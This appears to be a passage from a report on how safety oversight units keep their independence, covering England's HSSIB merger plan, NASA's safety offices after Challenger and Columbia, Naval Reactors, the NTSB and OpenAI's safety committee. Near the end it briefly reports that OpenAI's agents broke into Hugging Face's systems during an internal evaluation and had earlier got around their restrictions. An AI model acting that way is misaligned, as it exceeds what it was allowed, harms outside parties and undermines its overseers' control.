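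Morgan's party proposed an oversight committee. The health secretary would appoint its chair, and most of its members would come from outside the CQC. Benneyworth wanted a separate identity for the unit and a legal duty on the CQC to protect the safe space. Either proposal would have made interference harder. Macrae doubted that any wording could solve the problem, because investigating and regulating are fundamentally different jobs. Nuffield Trust's *What's in the new Health Bill?* concludes that some independence would be lost and that there was no clear case for the reorganisation.

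### Small savings and an unready host

HSSIB was too small for the merger to save much, although the impact assessment predicted savings from economies of scale. Gregory Stafford, a Conservative member of the committee, put HSSIB's annual budget at about £6 million. Dash estimated that the safety organisations created in recent years together cost at least £60 million a year. Saving a fifth of HSSIB's budget would have freed £1.2 million a year, or about 2% of Dash's figure. One extra public inquiry, ordered because families no longer trusted the investigator, could easily have cancelled out that saving.

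The CQC was also in poor condition to take on HSSIB's staff. Dash's earlier review of the CQC, published by DHSC, had found delays in inspections, a backlog of registrations and serious problems with new computer systems. At the hearing in May 2026, the CQC had neither a permanent chair nor a permanent chief executive. Benneyworth worried about the effect on her staff, who had worked hard to repair HSSIB's well-documented cultural problems.

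The government promised not to transfer the investigators until the CQC had improved. This resembles the hold points nuclear operators use, but a hold point needs a test the organisation can fail. Benneyworth said she had asked several times how DHSC would judge whether the CQC was ready and received no answer. Hunt thought it would take several years.

### The government changes its mind

The bill completed its final stages in the House of Commons on 7 and 8 September 2026 (Health Foundation, *Briefing*, 2026) and moved to the House of Lords. The government abandoned the merger in the week of 22 October. On the 22nd, DHSC updated its *Health Bill* fact sheet to reflect new proposals, including "preserving HSSIB's current status in legislation".

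The bill was still in the Lords in mid-November, according to *Health Bill 2026* (2026), an article by the law firm Weightmans. HSSIB would remain independent under the government's revised plan. It would also remain independent if the whole bill failed, because its status comes from the 2022 Act.

### What the maternity programme can tell us

The CQC has hosted maternity investigators in England since 2023, but this may not be a fair test of the merger, because the maternity programme might never have needed such a strict barrier. According to Dash's review, HSSIB could not keep the programme because the 2022 Act made no provision for maternity investigations. Jenkin challenged this account in a Commons debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Patient Safety Review*. Stafford later argued that the obstacle was the safe-space protections rather than a lack of powers.

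If Stafford is right, the maternity investigations didn't fit the secrecy Parliament was giving HSSIB. A likely reason is that parents want a full account of what happened to their own child, which is hard to provide without revealing what individual staff said. In that case, even years of hosting the programme successfully would not necessarily show that the CQC could keep HSSIB's evidence from its own inspectors.

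Hosting the maternity programme did not reassure the CQC about the conflict of interest. After about two and a half years as host, it told MPs that it had no complete solution to the conflict. If it had found one through the programme, it would probably have said so.

The CQC has housed two other bodies with some independence. Benneyworth thought Healthwatch England, which represents patients, offered useful lessons because it had its own board and identity. The National Guardian's Office supports staff who raise concerns, and Dash found that its place in the CQC had left it distant from the people it was meant to help. In the same review, she recommended moving HSSIB into the CQC and moving the work of both these bodies out. Neither body investigates incidents under protected disclosure, so their experience is more relevant to how a hosted unit keeps its identity than to how it keeps information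 confidential.

The maternity programme could still provide better evidence, because it changed hosts while continuing much the same work. Researchers could compare how many staff agreed to interviews, and how often investigators criticised the CQC, before and after the move. A sharp fall in either would be a warning against similar mergers. Even if neither fell, HSSIB's witnesses would have reason to worry, because they may have given investigators the kind of information that the maternity programme never promised to keep from the regulator.

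## Who a safety unit reports to and who pays for it

The dispute over HSSIB was about which organisation it should belong to. A safety unit that stays inside the organisation it checks can also lose influence, because whoever pays its staff and rules on its objections can weaken it without closing or renaming it. NASA is the best-documented example. It lost the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, and both times investigators found that its safety staff had little influence on key decisions.

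### The silent safety programme

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals in a booster joint, and hot gas escaped through it. In a teleconference with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center the evening before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which made the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold, but their managers overruled them. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the call. The team managing the countdown had no safety representative either, and no witness mentioned NASA's safety staff in many hours of testimony.

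The commission reported in its chapter "The Silent Safety Program" that the safety offices at Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center answered to the organisations they were supposed to check. The chief engineer at headquarters was responsible for safety and had a staff of 20. One of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

The wrong people also controlled waivers, which are formal permissions to go ahead although a requirement has not been met. In 1985 the manager of the booster project at Marshall placed a constraint on further launches because of damage to the seals, then waived it for six flights in a row before Challenger's last. The senior managers who approved that last launch did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

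The commission recommended a headquarters safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. It wanted the office to have direct authority over safety work throughout the agency, enough staff, and independence from the programmes. NASA set up the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. In February 1988 the office issued *Lessons Learned From Challenger*, which recorded general lessons for future programmes. A companion report applied them to the planned space station.

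Unlike his predecessors, Rodney reported directly to the administrator. But most safety staff still worked at the centres, and the programmes paid for much of their work. In 1990 congressional auditors recommended that NASA centralise the funding of its safety organisations, but NASA did not do so.

### How the shuttle programme came to buy its own safety reviews

NASA cut the shuttle's budget and workforce by 40% in the 1990s, according to Warwick, who reported on the Columbia inquiry for the aviation news service Flightglobal. An outside review in 1995 called the shuttle a mature system and some of its safety checks duplicative. The following year NASA handed most of the shuttle's daily operation to United Space Alliance, a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Government staff who had inspected the work themselves would now mostly monitor the contractor's inspections.

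The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that NASA's headquarters safety office still signed the certificate that a shuttle was ready to fly. However, each programme organised safety in its own way and bought reviewers' time from the centres, so the programme's budget determined how much safety work it got. The shuttle's programme manager was responsible for the vehicle's overall safety and had one person on the safety staff. At the Johnson Space Center, one official represented the centre, the shuttle programme and the headquarters safety office at important points in the process.

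In an invented example, a centre has 60 safety reviewers, and one programme pays for 48 of them. When the programme's budget falls by 40%, its manager cuts its reviewers in proportion, from 48 to 29, which leaves the centre with 41. If the centre has 600 hazard reports to examine each year, each reviewer's share rises from 10 to nearly 15. Reviewers then have less time for each report, although nobody decided that reviews should be less thorough and the office keeps its name, mandate and place on the organisation chart.

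Besides the lost capacity, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board objected that reviewers whose jobs depended on a programme had a reason not to obstruct it. When they did object, they could seldom carry out a detailed analysis of their own, and they had to argue in meetings where the other side usually had more information. *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, the Board's chapter on these findings, contrasts this with NASA's statement in its first briefings that any employee could stop work "at the mere glimmer of a problem". In practice, safety staff had often accepted critical risks without any analysis to support the decision.

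The shuttle programme also decided what counted as a problem. It chose not to classify the loss of foam from Atlantis in 2002 as an in-flight anomaly, and it let the deadline for analysing the event slip until after Columbia's flight. When foam struck Columbia, engineers asked for images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, and managers refused. Safety representatives attended the meetings, to which nobody had invited them in 1986, but they accepted the engineers' analysis and management's conclusions without challenge. NASA had not given them the means to do much there.

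### What the Board recommended

The Board wanted to take responsibility for technical requirements away from the people with a launch date to meet. Warwick quoted Board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In its summary, reproduced by Spaceflight Now, the Board asked for a technical authority with complete control over specifications, requirements and waivers to them.

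It recommended that this independent technical authority be the only body that could waive a technical standard. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly, analyse trends and hazards across the whole shuttle, and independently verify that each launch was ready. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. A separate recommendation was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and line authority over all the shuttle's safety staff.

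These changes would take longer than fixing the foam, and NASA could easily lose interest in them once the shuttle was flying again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore required NASA to prepare a detailed plan for them before the next flight. It also asked NASA to report its progress to Congress every year as part of the budget review.

### Why the first version lasted about a year

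NASA's first independent technical authority was in place by early 2005. The chief engineer issued warrants to individual engineers, each making the holder responsible for the technical standards of one system or discipline. A programme that wanted to depart from a standard had to go to the warrant holder.

In 2006 NASA dropped the warrants under a new administrator, Michael Griffin. The warrant holders had formed a second chain of command alongside the centres' engineering departments, where most of NASA's engineers worked, and this made it unclear who was responsible for a technical answer. Griffin preferred to balance the programmes against the centres. Programme managers would control money and schedules, while the centres would be responsible for engineering quality and exercise technical authority through their own senior engineers.

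The result differs from the Board's design in several ways.

| The Board's recommendation | NASA's arrangement after 2006 |
|---|---|
| The technical authority alone grants waivers | The authority must agree, and the programme manager must accept the remaining risk |
| Headquarters funds the authority directly | Money that programmes don't control pays the people who hold the authority, mostly at the centres |
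| The authority has no responsibility for cost or schedule | Its holders have none, but they work for centre directors, whose centres depend on programmes for work |
| The headquarters safety office has line authority over the shuttle's safety staff | Safety staff belong to their centres and exercise authority that headquarters delegates |

The change brought the authority closer to the work and made it less independent. Programmes also continued to pay for much of the engineering and safety labour under the people who hold that authority. These people can refuse to sign, but the programme may still be paying for the analysis they need to justify a refusal.

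### How a waiver or a dispute works now

NASA has three technical authorities, one for engineering, one for safety and mission assurance, and one for health and medical matters. The administrator delegates each authority through a senior official at headquarters to named people at the centres.

1. The team asks for a waiver in writing and explains what could go wrong. The request goes to whoever owns the requirement, so a programme can't waive a headquarters standard by itself.
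2. The engineering and safety authorities each judge whether the risk is acceptable on technical grounds. They may agree, refuse, or ask for something else, such as a shorter test.
3. If the valve could endanger astronauts, those who would take the risk must consent, normally through the office that represents them.
4. The programme manager formally accepts the remaining risk. The technical authorities' agreement doesn't relieve the manager of responsibility for the lander.

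If the safety authority refuses, the manager can take the dispute to the next level of management. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their differing positions and their recommendations, and brief that level together. If the dispute isn't settled there, it continues up both the programme's line and the technical line, and the administrator makes the final decision.

Anyone on the team can start the same process. An engineer who disagrees with a decision may support it anyway or register a formal dissent, which obliges higher-level managers to review the matter and give an answer. While a dissent is pending, a manager may continue the work at risk, provided that the next level up knows. This prevents one objection from halting a whole programme, but the team may finish the disputed work before anyone rules on the dissent.

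An engineer can also turn to the NASA Engineering and Safety Center (NESC), founded in 2003 after the loss of Columbia. The centre has its own budget and a small core staff, and it borrows specialists from across NASA, industry and universities. Anybody at NASA may ask it to look at a problem. If it accepts the lander valve case, it can assemble a team that has no stake in the lander, run the cold test itself, and give its findings to both sides, but it can't stop a launch. NASA's *2025 NESC Technical Update* describes independent testing, analysis and assessment of high-risk projects as the focus of the year's work.

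Woods used the phrase "cold water and an empty gun" for safety units that raise problems but can't help solve them. The centre addresses this weakness by offering a programme free expert help along with the bad news. It also gives a dissenting engineer evidence to bring to the next meeting, which the engineers who wanted images of Columbia's wing never had.

### The case against separate reviewers

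Independent reviewers can lose touch with the work, as the Defense Science Board found with some red teams, and may also lose the engineers' respect. Good engineers often prefer designing spacecraft to checking them, and a programme may dismiss objections from people who haven't built anything for ten years. The warrant holders of 2005 faced both risks, which is part of the argument for the move to the centres.

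The shuttle programme's experience doesn't suggest that funding safety staff from the programme they review makes them effective. Its safety staff took the programme's money and sat in its meetings, but they still knew less than the engineers and had little standing among them. They lacked the time and equipment to investigate for themselves. The NASA Engineering and Safety Center has both, and its reputation extends beyond spaceflight. In 2010 the US road-safety agency asked it to examine whether faulty electronics were making Toyota cars accelerate unexpectedly. Its specialists also come from working engineering jobs, so they keep their skills, but they may later have to work with the people they criticised.

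In *Assessing NASA's Safety Culture*, Boin and Schulman (2008) object to the Board's reasoning, not to independence itself. The Board measured NASA against high-reliability theory, which grew out of studies of organisations such as nuclear power stations and air traffic control that run dangerous technology with very few serious failures. The Board's models included the Navy's submarine safety programme and Naval Reactors, which oversees the Navy's nuclear propulsion. Boin and Schulman argue that the Board misread this research, which described how a few successful organisations worked but did not show that copying their features would make another organisation safe. In their view, NASA's human spaceflight programme has never been a high-reliability organisation and could not become one. Air traffic controllers can keep aircraft on the ground until conditions are safe, but every launch of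 an experimental spacecraft involves risks that nobody can remove. They prefer to judge NASA as a "reliability-seeking" organisation.

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2015) adds that the theory confuses reliability with safety. A valve that opens on every command is reliable, but it is dangerous if the command comes at the wrong moment. A reviewer who checks only that each part meets its specification would miss this danger.

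These criticisms weaken the Board's choice of models more than its findings about funding and waivers. A programme that pays its own reviewers and rules on its own waivers has a conflict of interest, whether or not one accepts high-reliability theory. Silbey (2009), reviewing research on safety culture, argues that talk of culture tends to hide inequalities of power and authority, and the Board's recommendations on funding and waivers at least address those inequalities directly. Boin and Schulman's argument does, however, change what one should expect from a technical authority. If some risk is unavoidable, the authority's job is mostly to make sure that someone not responsible for meeting a launch date has judged how much risk is acceptable.

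The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the reforms worked. After Columbia was lost, the shuttle flew 22 more times without a fatal accident. NASA had lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68%. NASA had also changed the fuel tank and begun inspecting the shuttle in orbit, so even a much longer safe run wouldn't have shown what the technical authority contributed.

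### The cuts and the reorganisation of 2025 and 2026

Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an outside body, in 1968, after the Apollo 1 fire, to advise NASA and Congress on safety. In early 2025 the panel's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) credited NASA with meaningful progress on the panel's broad recommendations of recent years. During 2025 nearly 4,000 of NASA's roughly 18,000 civil servants agreed to leave. According to SpaceQ's *NASA Faces Structural and Budgetary Challenges in Low Earth Orbit*, the panel warned in its next report that NASA's staff would shrink to its smallest size since 1960 and that the agency was losing the technical oversight it needed.

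According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026), NASA's safety panel set out four principles for technical authority: independence from cost and schedule pressure, the same standards in every programme, adequate resources, and sustained support from leaders. The panel worried that departures, leadership changes and uncertain budgets would make oversight harder to maintain, but its chair, Susan Helms, commended NASA for improving its risk management during 2025 despite the turbulence.

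NASA now buys much of its human spaceflight from companies under fixed-price contracts. The panel also found that this form of contract had directly influenced how many engineers worked on a spacecraft, how it was verified and how open the company was. Under such a contract, NASA's reviewers can keep all their authority inside the agency and still struggle to see the design. Administrator Jared Isaacman agreed that NASA should reconsider how it buys spacecraft, and NASA plans to convert some contractors' jobs into civil service posts, partly reversing the 1990s shift towards contractors.

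Who decides what counts as an accident also became an issue again with Boeing's Starliner capsule. Several of its thrusters failed in June 2024 as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station on a test flight. NASA announced in February 2026, some 20 months later, that it had classified the mission as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. The panel recommended that NASA require a timely declaration of any mishap or high-visibility close call.

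Then, in May 2026, NASA (2026) announced a reorganisation that merged four of its mission directorates into two, left the science directorate alone, and had all three report directly to the administrator. The associate administrator, Amit Kshatriya, to whom the centre directors report, also became chief engineer. NASA presented this as a way to preserve autonomy in critical engineering decisions, and promised no compulsory redundancies.

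NASA's view has some merit. The official in charge of engineering authority now also manages the centres that exercise it, while the missions report to someone else, and the two reporting lines meet only at the administrator. But an engineer who loses an argument with the chief engineer can no longer appeal to an associate administrator who has not already taken a side. The next person up is the administrator, who now runs the missions directly. Kshatriya also has two large jobs, and he used to lead the programme office responsible for returning astronauts to the Moon.

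Kennedy's new director, Brian Hughes, is also NASA's senior director of launch operations, according to The Spokesman-Review's *NASA reorganization shuffle combines programs, lands KSC new director*. If NASA still delegates technical authority through the centre directors, people who may have to object to a launch work for the person in charge of launching. The Challenger commission criticised much the same arrangement at Kennedy in 1986. A safety officer there could still take an objection past Hughes to headquarters, which was harder to do in 1986.

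Isaacman also told staff that NASA would rotate people with operational experience into important headquarters functions. That would help with the complaint that reviewers are out of touch, but a reviewer who expects to return to a programme in two years has some reason to judge it leniently.

NASA's May announcement doesn't mention the Office of Safety and Mission Assurance, the successor to Rodney's office, and it gives no figure for how many of the people who left in 2025 had held technical authority or worked in safety. The inspector general's recent work doesn't provide this information either. NASA OIG's *Semiannual Report* (2026) highlights audits of commercial spacecraft, launch sites, spacesuits and a satellite mission. The office made 13 recommendations between April and September 2026, while 101 remained unimplemented, nearly as many as it would make in four years at that rate.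 The official performing the inspector general's duties since December 2024 was still awaiting Senate confirmation, so the office's own leadership was also unsettled. David (2026), in *New Report*, lists the five main challenges that the office identified for NASA that November. The closest to this subject is the broad challenge of sustaining "mission critical capabilities and support services".

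The safety panel can comment on all this but can't order anything. In a February report, it recommended that NASA re-examine the plan for Artemis III, then intended as the first crewed Moon landing since Apollo. Two days later, NASA announced major changes to the Artemis programme, which Isaacman said were already on the way. In October, the panel was preparing to ask him to re-examine the landing planned for Artemis IV as well, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (2026).

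## Laws and orders that protect a safety function

NASA could drop its first technical authority after about a year because it had created the authority through its own policies, which it could change without anyone's permission. A safety unit with a legal basis is harder to weaken, but the law may protect only some parts of it. For example, a statute can guarantee that an investigator exists without guaranteeing enough staff to carry out investigations.

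### Six instruments and who can undo them

The table lists six instruments from easiest to hardest to undo. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. A consent order is a settlement that a regulator can enforce with penalties.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What it usually protects | What it usually leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal policy | Managers, often without telling anyone outside | Powers and actual use, while managers support them | Everything, once they stop |
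| Board charter | The board | Powers; independence from executives | Independence from the board; staff; money |
| Executive order | The president who signed it, or a later one | Existence, powers and reporting lines inside government | Money, which Congress votes |
| Commitment to a regulator | The organisation, with whatever notice or consent it agreed to | Existence and powers | Staff and actual use, unless the regulator checks them |
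| Consent order | The regulator or a court | Powers; actual use, if the order requires records and outside assessors | The number and skill of the staff |
| Statute | The legislature, or a court that finds it unconstitutional | Existence and powers; sometimes independence | Money; staff; actual use |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A president can revoke an executive order with one signature, but the agency bound by it can't. Ending a commitment may require both sides' consent, but a regulator that loses interest can stop enforcing it.

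An organisation can easily change wording it wrote itself, as OpenAI has done with its mission statement. Its nine tax filings for 2016 to 2024 contain six versions, which *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) sets out in full. The latest version drops the word "safely". OpenAI said the wording had changed to serve the same goal, and no outsider had to approve the change.

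A law or order that is hard to undo may still require very little. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, penalises a developer that breaks its own published safety framework. This makes developers more likely to keep their commitments, but also gives them a reason to commit to less. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with SB 53 and with European rules. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, considers the new framework weaker than the company's older Preparedness Framework. The older document makes an internal Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and the campaigners found no such duty in the new one.

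### Naval Reactors

The most thoroughly protected organisation of this kind is Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the nuclear reactors that power American submarines and aircraft carriers. Hyman Rickover, a naval officer, built it up from the late 1940s while working for both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that then controlled nuclear technology.

Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in the mid-1970s. Its regulators became the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most of its other staff joined a new energy research agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. Naval Reactors stayed intact. Half of it belonged to the Navy, so the break-up affected only the other half, which the law creating the Department of Energy transferred by name. Rickover also remained in charge throughout and had powerful supporters in Congress.

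He retired on 31 January 1982. The next day President Reagan signed Executive Order 12344, which put into writing an arrangement that had depended heavily on one man. The text, published by the Reagan Library (1982), has these main terms:

- One person directs the programme in both departments and must have technical experience of naval nuclear propulsion.
- The director serves eight years. The energy and Navy secretaries can shorten or extend the term only if they both agree.
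- In the Navy, the director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the service's most senior officer. In the Department of Energy, the director reports to the secretary through an assistant secretary. The director also has direct access to both secretaries.
- The director sets and enforces reactor safety standards, and has a say in choosing and training the people who run the reactors.

Suppose the Navy wants to postpone a reactor inspection to keep a submarine at sea, and the director refuses. An admiral who is short of submarines can complain to the Navy secretary, but the Navy secretary can't end the director's term without the energy secretary, who isn't responsible for deploying submarines. The term's length also helps. It lasts eight years, the longest standard assignment in the American armed forces, so a director who has just begun has little reason to please whoever decides the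 next posting. However, a president who wanted the inspection postponed could instruct both secretaries.

Any later president could also have revoked the order, so in 1984 Congress required its terms to stay in force until a law changed them. In 1999 Congress moved the energy side of Naval Reactors into a new agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, but the U.S. Code's *Deputy Administrator for Naval Reactors* section preserved the director's responsibilities under the order. In December 2025 Congress added the rule to the main body of military law, as the U.S. Code's *Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* section records.

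The order therefore protects the organisation's existence, powers, leadership and access to information, and to some extent its staff. It doesn't guarantee a budget. The director manages the programme's finances, but Congress decides how much money the programme gets.

The legal protection's contribution to safety is harder to determine, because Naval Reactors had earned its reputation, and survived the largest reorganisation in its history, before President Reagan signed the order protecting it. Naval Reactors is also a poor model for a separate review unit, because it designs and buys the reactors as well as setting their safety standards. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board admired it but wanted NASA's technical authority to have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The director of Naval Reactors is responsible for cost and schedule as well as safety, and the order relies on the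 director's technical experience and long term of office to keep these in balance.

### The National Transportation Safety Board

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft crashes and other serious transport accidents in the United States. Congress created it in 1967 with administrative ties to the Department of Transportation, which also contained the aviation regulator. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 cut those ties. Congress reasoned that an investigator could not do its job properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from other agencies. Opponents of moving HSSIB into the CQC later made much the same argument.

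The president nominates the board's five members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. Under the Act, the president may remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 5 May 2025 the White House sent one member, Alvin Brown, a short email ending his appointment immediately. The email gave no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*, and Brown sued a month later.

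His case depended on another, in which the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three on 29 June 2026 that Congress could not restrict the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency. The majority reasoned that the constitution gives all executive power to an elected president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar commissions at will. The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve because of its distinct history.

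On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed Brown's case, although the NTSB might have seemed to qualify for another exception because it mostly investigates and recommends. According to RedState's *Judge Upholds Trump's Firing of NTSB Official, Rejects Racial Discrimination Claim* (2026), she accepted that Trump had breached the statute but held that it could not bind him because board members exercise executive power, for example by investigating accidents, helping law enforcement and issuing binding regulations. Brown's term would have ended that December anyway, so winning would have restored him for only two months.

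Trump removed three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in May 2025, the month they voted to keep officials from his cost-cutting programme out of the commission's headquarters, where the officials planned to dismiss staff. A judge reinstated the three, but an appeals court reversed his ruling, and the judge closed the case on 30 November 2026 (Bicycle Retailer and Industry News, *Fired CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge*, 2026).

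The removals have also brought the NTSB closer to losing its quorum, the three members it needs to carry out its duties. The White House removed a second member, Todd Inman, in March 2026, the month John DeLeeuw joined. In May the Senate confirmed the vice-chairman, Michael Graham, for a term until the end of 2030, but on 28 August the NTSB (2026) announced that he would retire on 2 October. AVweb reported that unless somebody else was seated first, his departure would leave three members: DeLeeuw, Tom Chapman and the chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy.

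If each member has a 10% chance of leaving during a year, independently of the others, and nobody is replaced, a board of five has about a 0.9% chance of falling below its quorum of three. The chance is about 5% for a board of four and 27% for a board of three. The board has had only three members before, from January to August 2018, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, but at that time no president had recently shown that he could dismiss a member by email.

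The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules among the tools Congress still has, because the Senate can prevent a commission from acting by withholding confirmations. But a president who can remove members at will can also use a quorum rule this way, by dismissing one member of a three-member board and nominating no replacement. Investigators could presumably keep collecting evidence, but the board could not formally decide what had caused an accident.

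The 1974 Act still protects the NTSB's existence and its separation from the transport department, so no president can merge the two without Congress. But the board's members have lost their protection from dismissal by the president, which matters most when an investigation leads to a federal agency, such as the one that runs air traffic control. There is a reasonable case for that change, since voters can't hold anyone responsible for an official whom nobody can dismiss, although the 1974 Act did allow dismissal for neglect or misconduct.

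### Meta's privacy reviews

A consent order can regulate a company's daily work more closely than most statutes do. In 2019 the FTC accused Meta, then called Facebook, of violating an earlier privacy order. The company agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order. Meta must review the privacy risks of any "new or modified product, service, or practice" before launching it, and record its decision. A committee of independent directors oversees the programme. The chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, can't dismiss the compliance officers on his own and must certify every quarter that the company is complying. An outside assessor examines the programme every two years.

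These terms protect the reviews' existence and independence, and they require Meta to prove that it carries out the reviews. They don't set a number of reviewers or require a person to do each review. In May 2025 NPR reported, from internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A line team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions. In October 2025 Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation, and that managers had told staff that better technical controls had made some roles unnecessary.

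Meta is right that experienced reviewers shouldn't spend their time on changes to the colour of a button, and that software may apply a simple rule more consistently than tired people. The danger is that the software will class some risky changes as routine. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 200 carry a serious privacy risk, and software correctly sends 95% of those to a human reviewer. The other ten would launch without a specialist having looked at them, and each would have a complete review record.

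An outsider can't tell from the order or the job cuts how often this happens at Meta. The assessor is better placed to judge, and in 2023 the FTC said the assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in Meta's privacy programme. But the assessor's findings matter only if the FTC acts on them, and since the Supreme Court's decision, the president can remove any commissioner who wants to enforce the order or refuses to relax it.

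### The terms on OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a group of board members who oversee how the company develops and releases its models. Its powers came from a September 2024 board resolution, which the board could have changed by itself. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that had controlled the business kept the power to appoint its directors and about 26% of its value, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

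The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities in their states and could have opposed the plan, but they agreed not to in exchange for commitments. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments made to Delaware. The terms in the table come from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The table compares them with what people outside the company could verify by September 2026, based largely on Not For Private Gain's account.

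| Term | What outsiders can verify |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest" | That the rule is in the company's founding document, but not what directors consider in a meeting |
| The committee has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions | Very little, since OpenAI has not explained publicly which actions this covers |
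| The committee can require precautions "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems" | Only the occasions that somebody makes public |
| The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, and receives the company board's information | Which boards the chair sits on, but not what he receives |
| Within a year, at least one more director must sit only on the nonprofit's board | Whether OpenAI has named one |
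| The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs, without charge | No figures for the committee |
| The company must report publicly every year on progress toward its mission | Whether a report appears, though it need not describe the committee's decisions |

These terms are stronger than a board resolution. California's memorandum ends only if both sides agree in writing, and either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco. The committee may also stop a release "even where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so it doesn't have to prove that a model has failed a test.

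The protection is weaker against changes to the committee itself. OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before agreeing to a change of control or moving its headquarters out of the state. For a material change to the committee's authority, it promises "advance notice" with no minimum period. The attorney general could still argue in court that the change broke the promise to maintain the committee's powers, but he might have very little time to prepare.

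The term on resources has a similar weakness. If the company and the nonprofit disagree about what the nonprofit needs, the nonprofit's board decides. But nearly all its members also sit on the company's board, so siding with the nonprofit would mean ruling against a company they help to run. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members are part-time, had any dedicated staff. By September 2026 OpenAI had added two directors to both boards but had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by late October.

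The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He said the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, that its requests for information had caused other delays, and that nobody had resisted. This is encouraging, but the public learned of it through the lawsuit rather than through anything in the commitments. Kolter's account also leaves out which models the committee delayed and why.

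The committee faced a harder test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, during an internal evaluation, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier incidents in which agents got around their restrictions. The committee's remit covers development as well as release, but the only drastic step named in its terms is halting a release, and the break-in happened before any release.

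As of September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, and the document mentioned neither the new corporate structure nor the committee's power to halt a release. Staff who follow the framework could therefore overlook a power that two attorneys general had negotiated. The NRC had similarly failed to update its directive after closing AEOD.

### The risk of protecting an outdated design

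A law that protects a good arrangement will continue to protect it after it stops working. The stated aim of Executive Order 12344 was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices" of the past. That may suit naval reactors, whose basic technology has changed slowly, but it would suit AI companies less well. A legislature that had copied the OpenAI terms into a statute in 2025, with halting a release as the main power, might now have to amend that statute to deal with dangerous behaviour during testing.

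Laws also lock in omissions, which is how HSSIB lost England's maternity investigations, according to Dash. The Congressional Research Service warns that safeguards such as quorum rules and requirements for large majorities could stop an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

These are good reasons to be careful about what a law fixes. The protection for Naval Reactors has lasted partly because it is attached to a director and a set of functions rather than to a place on the organisation chart. Congress could therefore move the energy side into a new agency in 1999 without rewriting the director's powers. California's memorandum similarly requires the safety committee "or any successor committee" to consider only the mission.

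A law can also let an organisation choose its own structure but control how it changes that structure, as Licence Condition 36 does for British nuclear operators. This approach needs a regulator with the expertise to judge a proposed change and the independence to refuse it, so the regulator's staff and legal protection matter as much as the operator's.

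## What a successor office has to take over

Congress transferred the energy side of Naval Reactors by name, but most safety units get a vaguer instruction, such as "all functions" will pass to another body. Somebody then has to work out what those functions are. According to the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Principles on Transfer of Information or Responsibilities*, British public bodies too often plan the transfer of information badly, underfund it and start it too late.

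### Going through the handover

*Legal powers* usually belong to a particular office or post. When the US Department of the Interior divided its offshore regulator, the department's *Establishment of the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management* (2011) gave the new safety bureau an explicit list of powers, including summoning witnesses, levying penalties and suspending work. If no order names the new holder of a power, a company can refuse to hand over documents by arguing that the official who asked for them had no authority.

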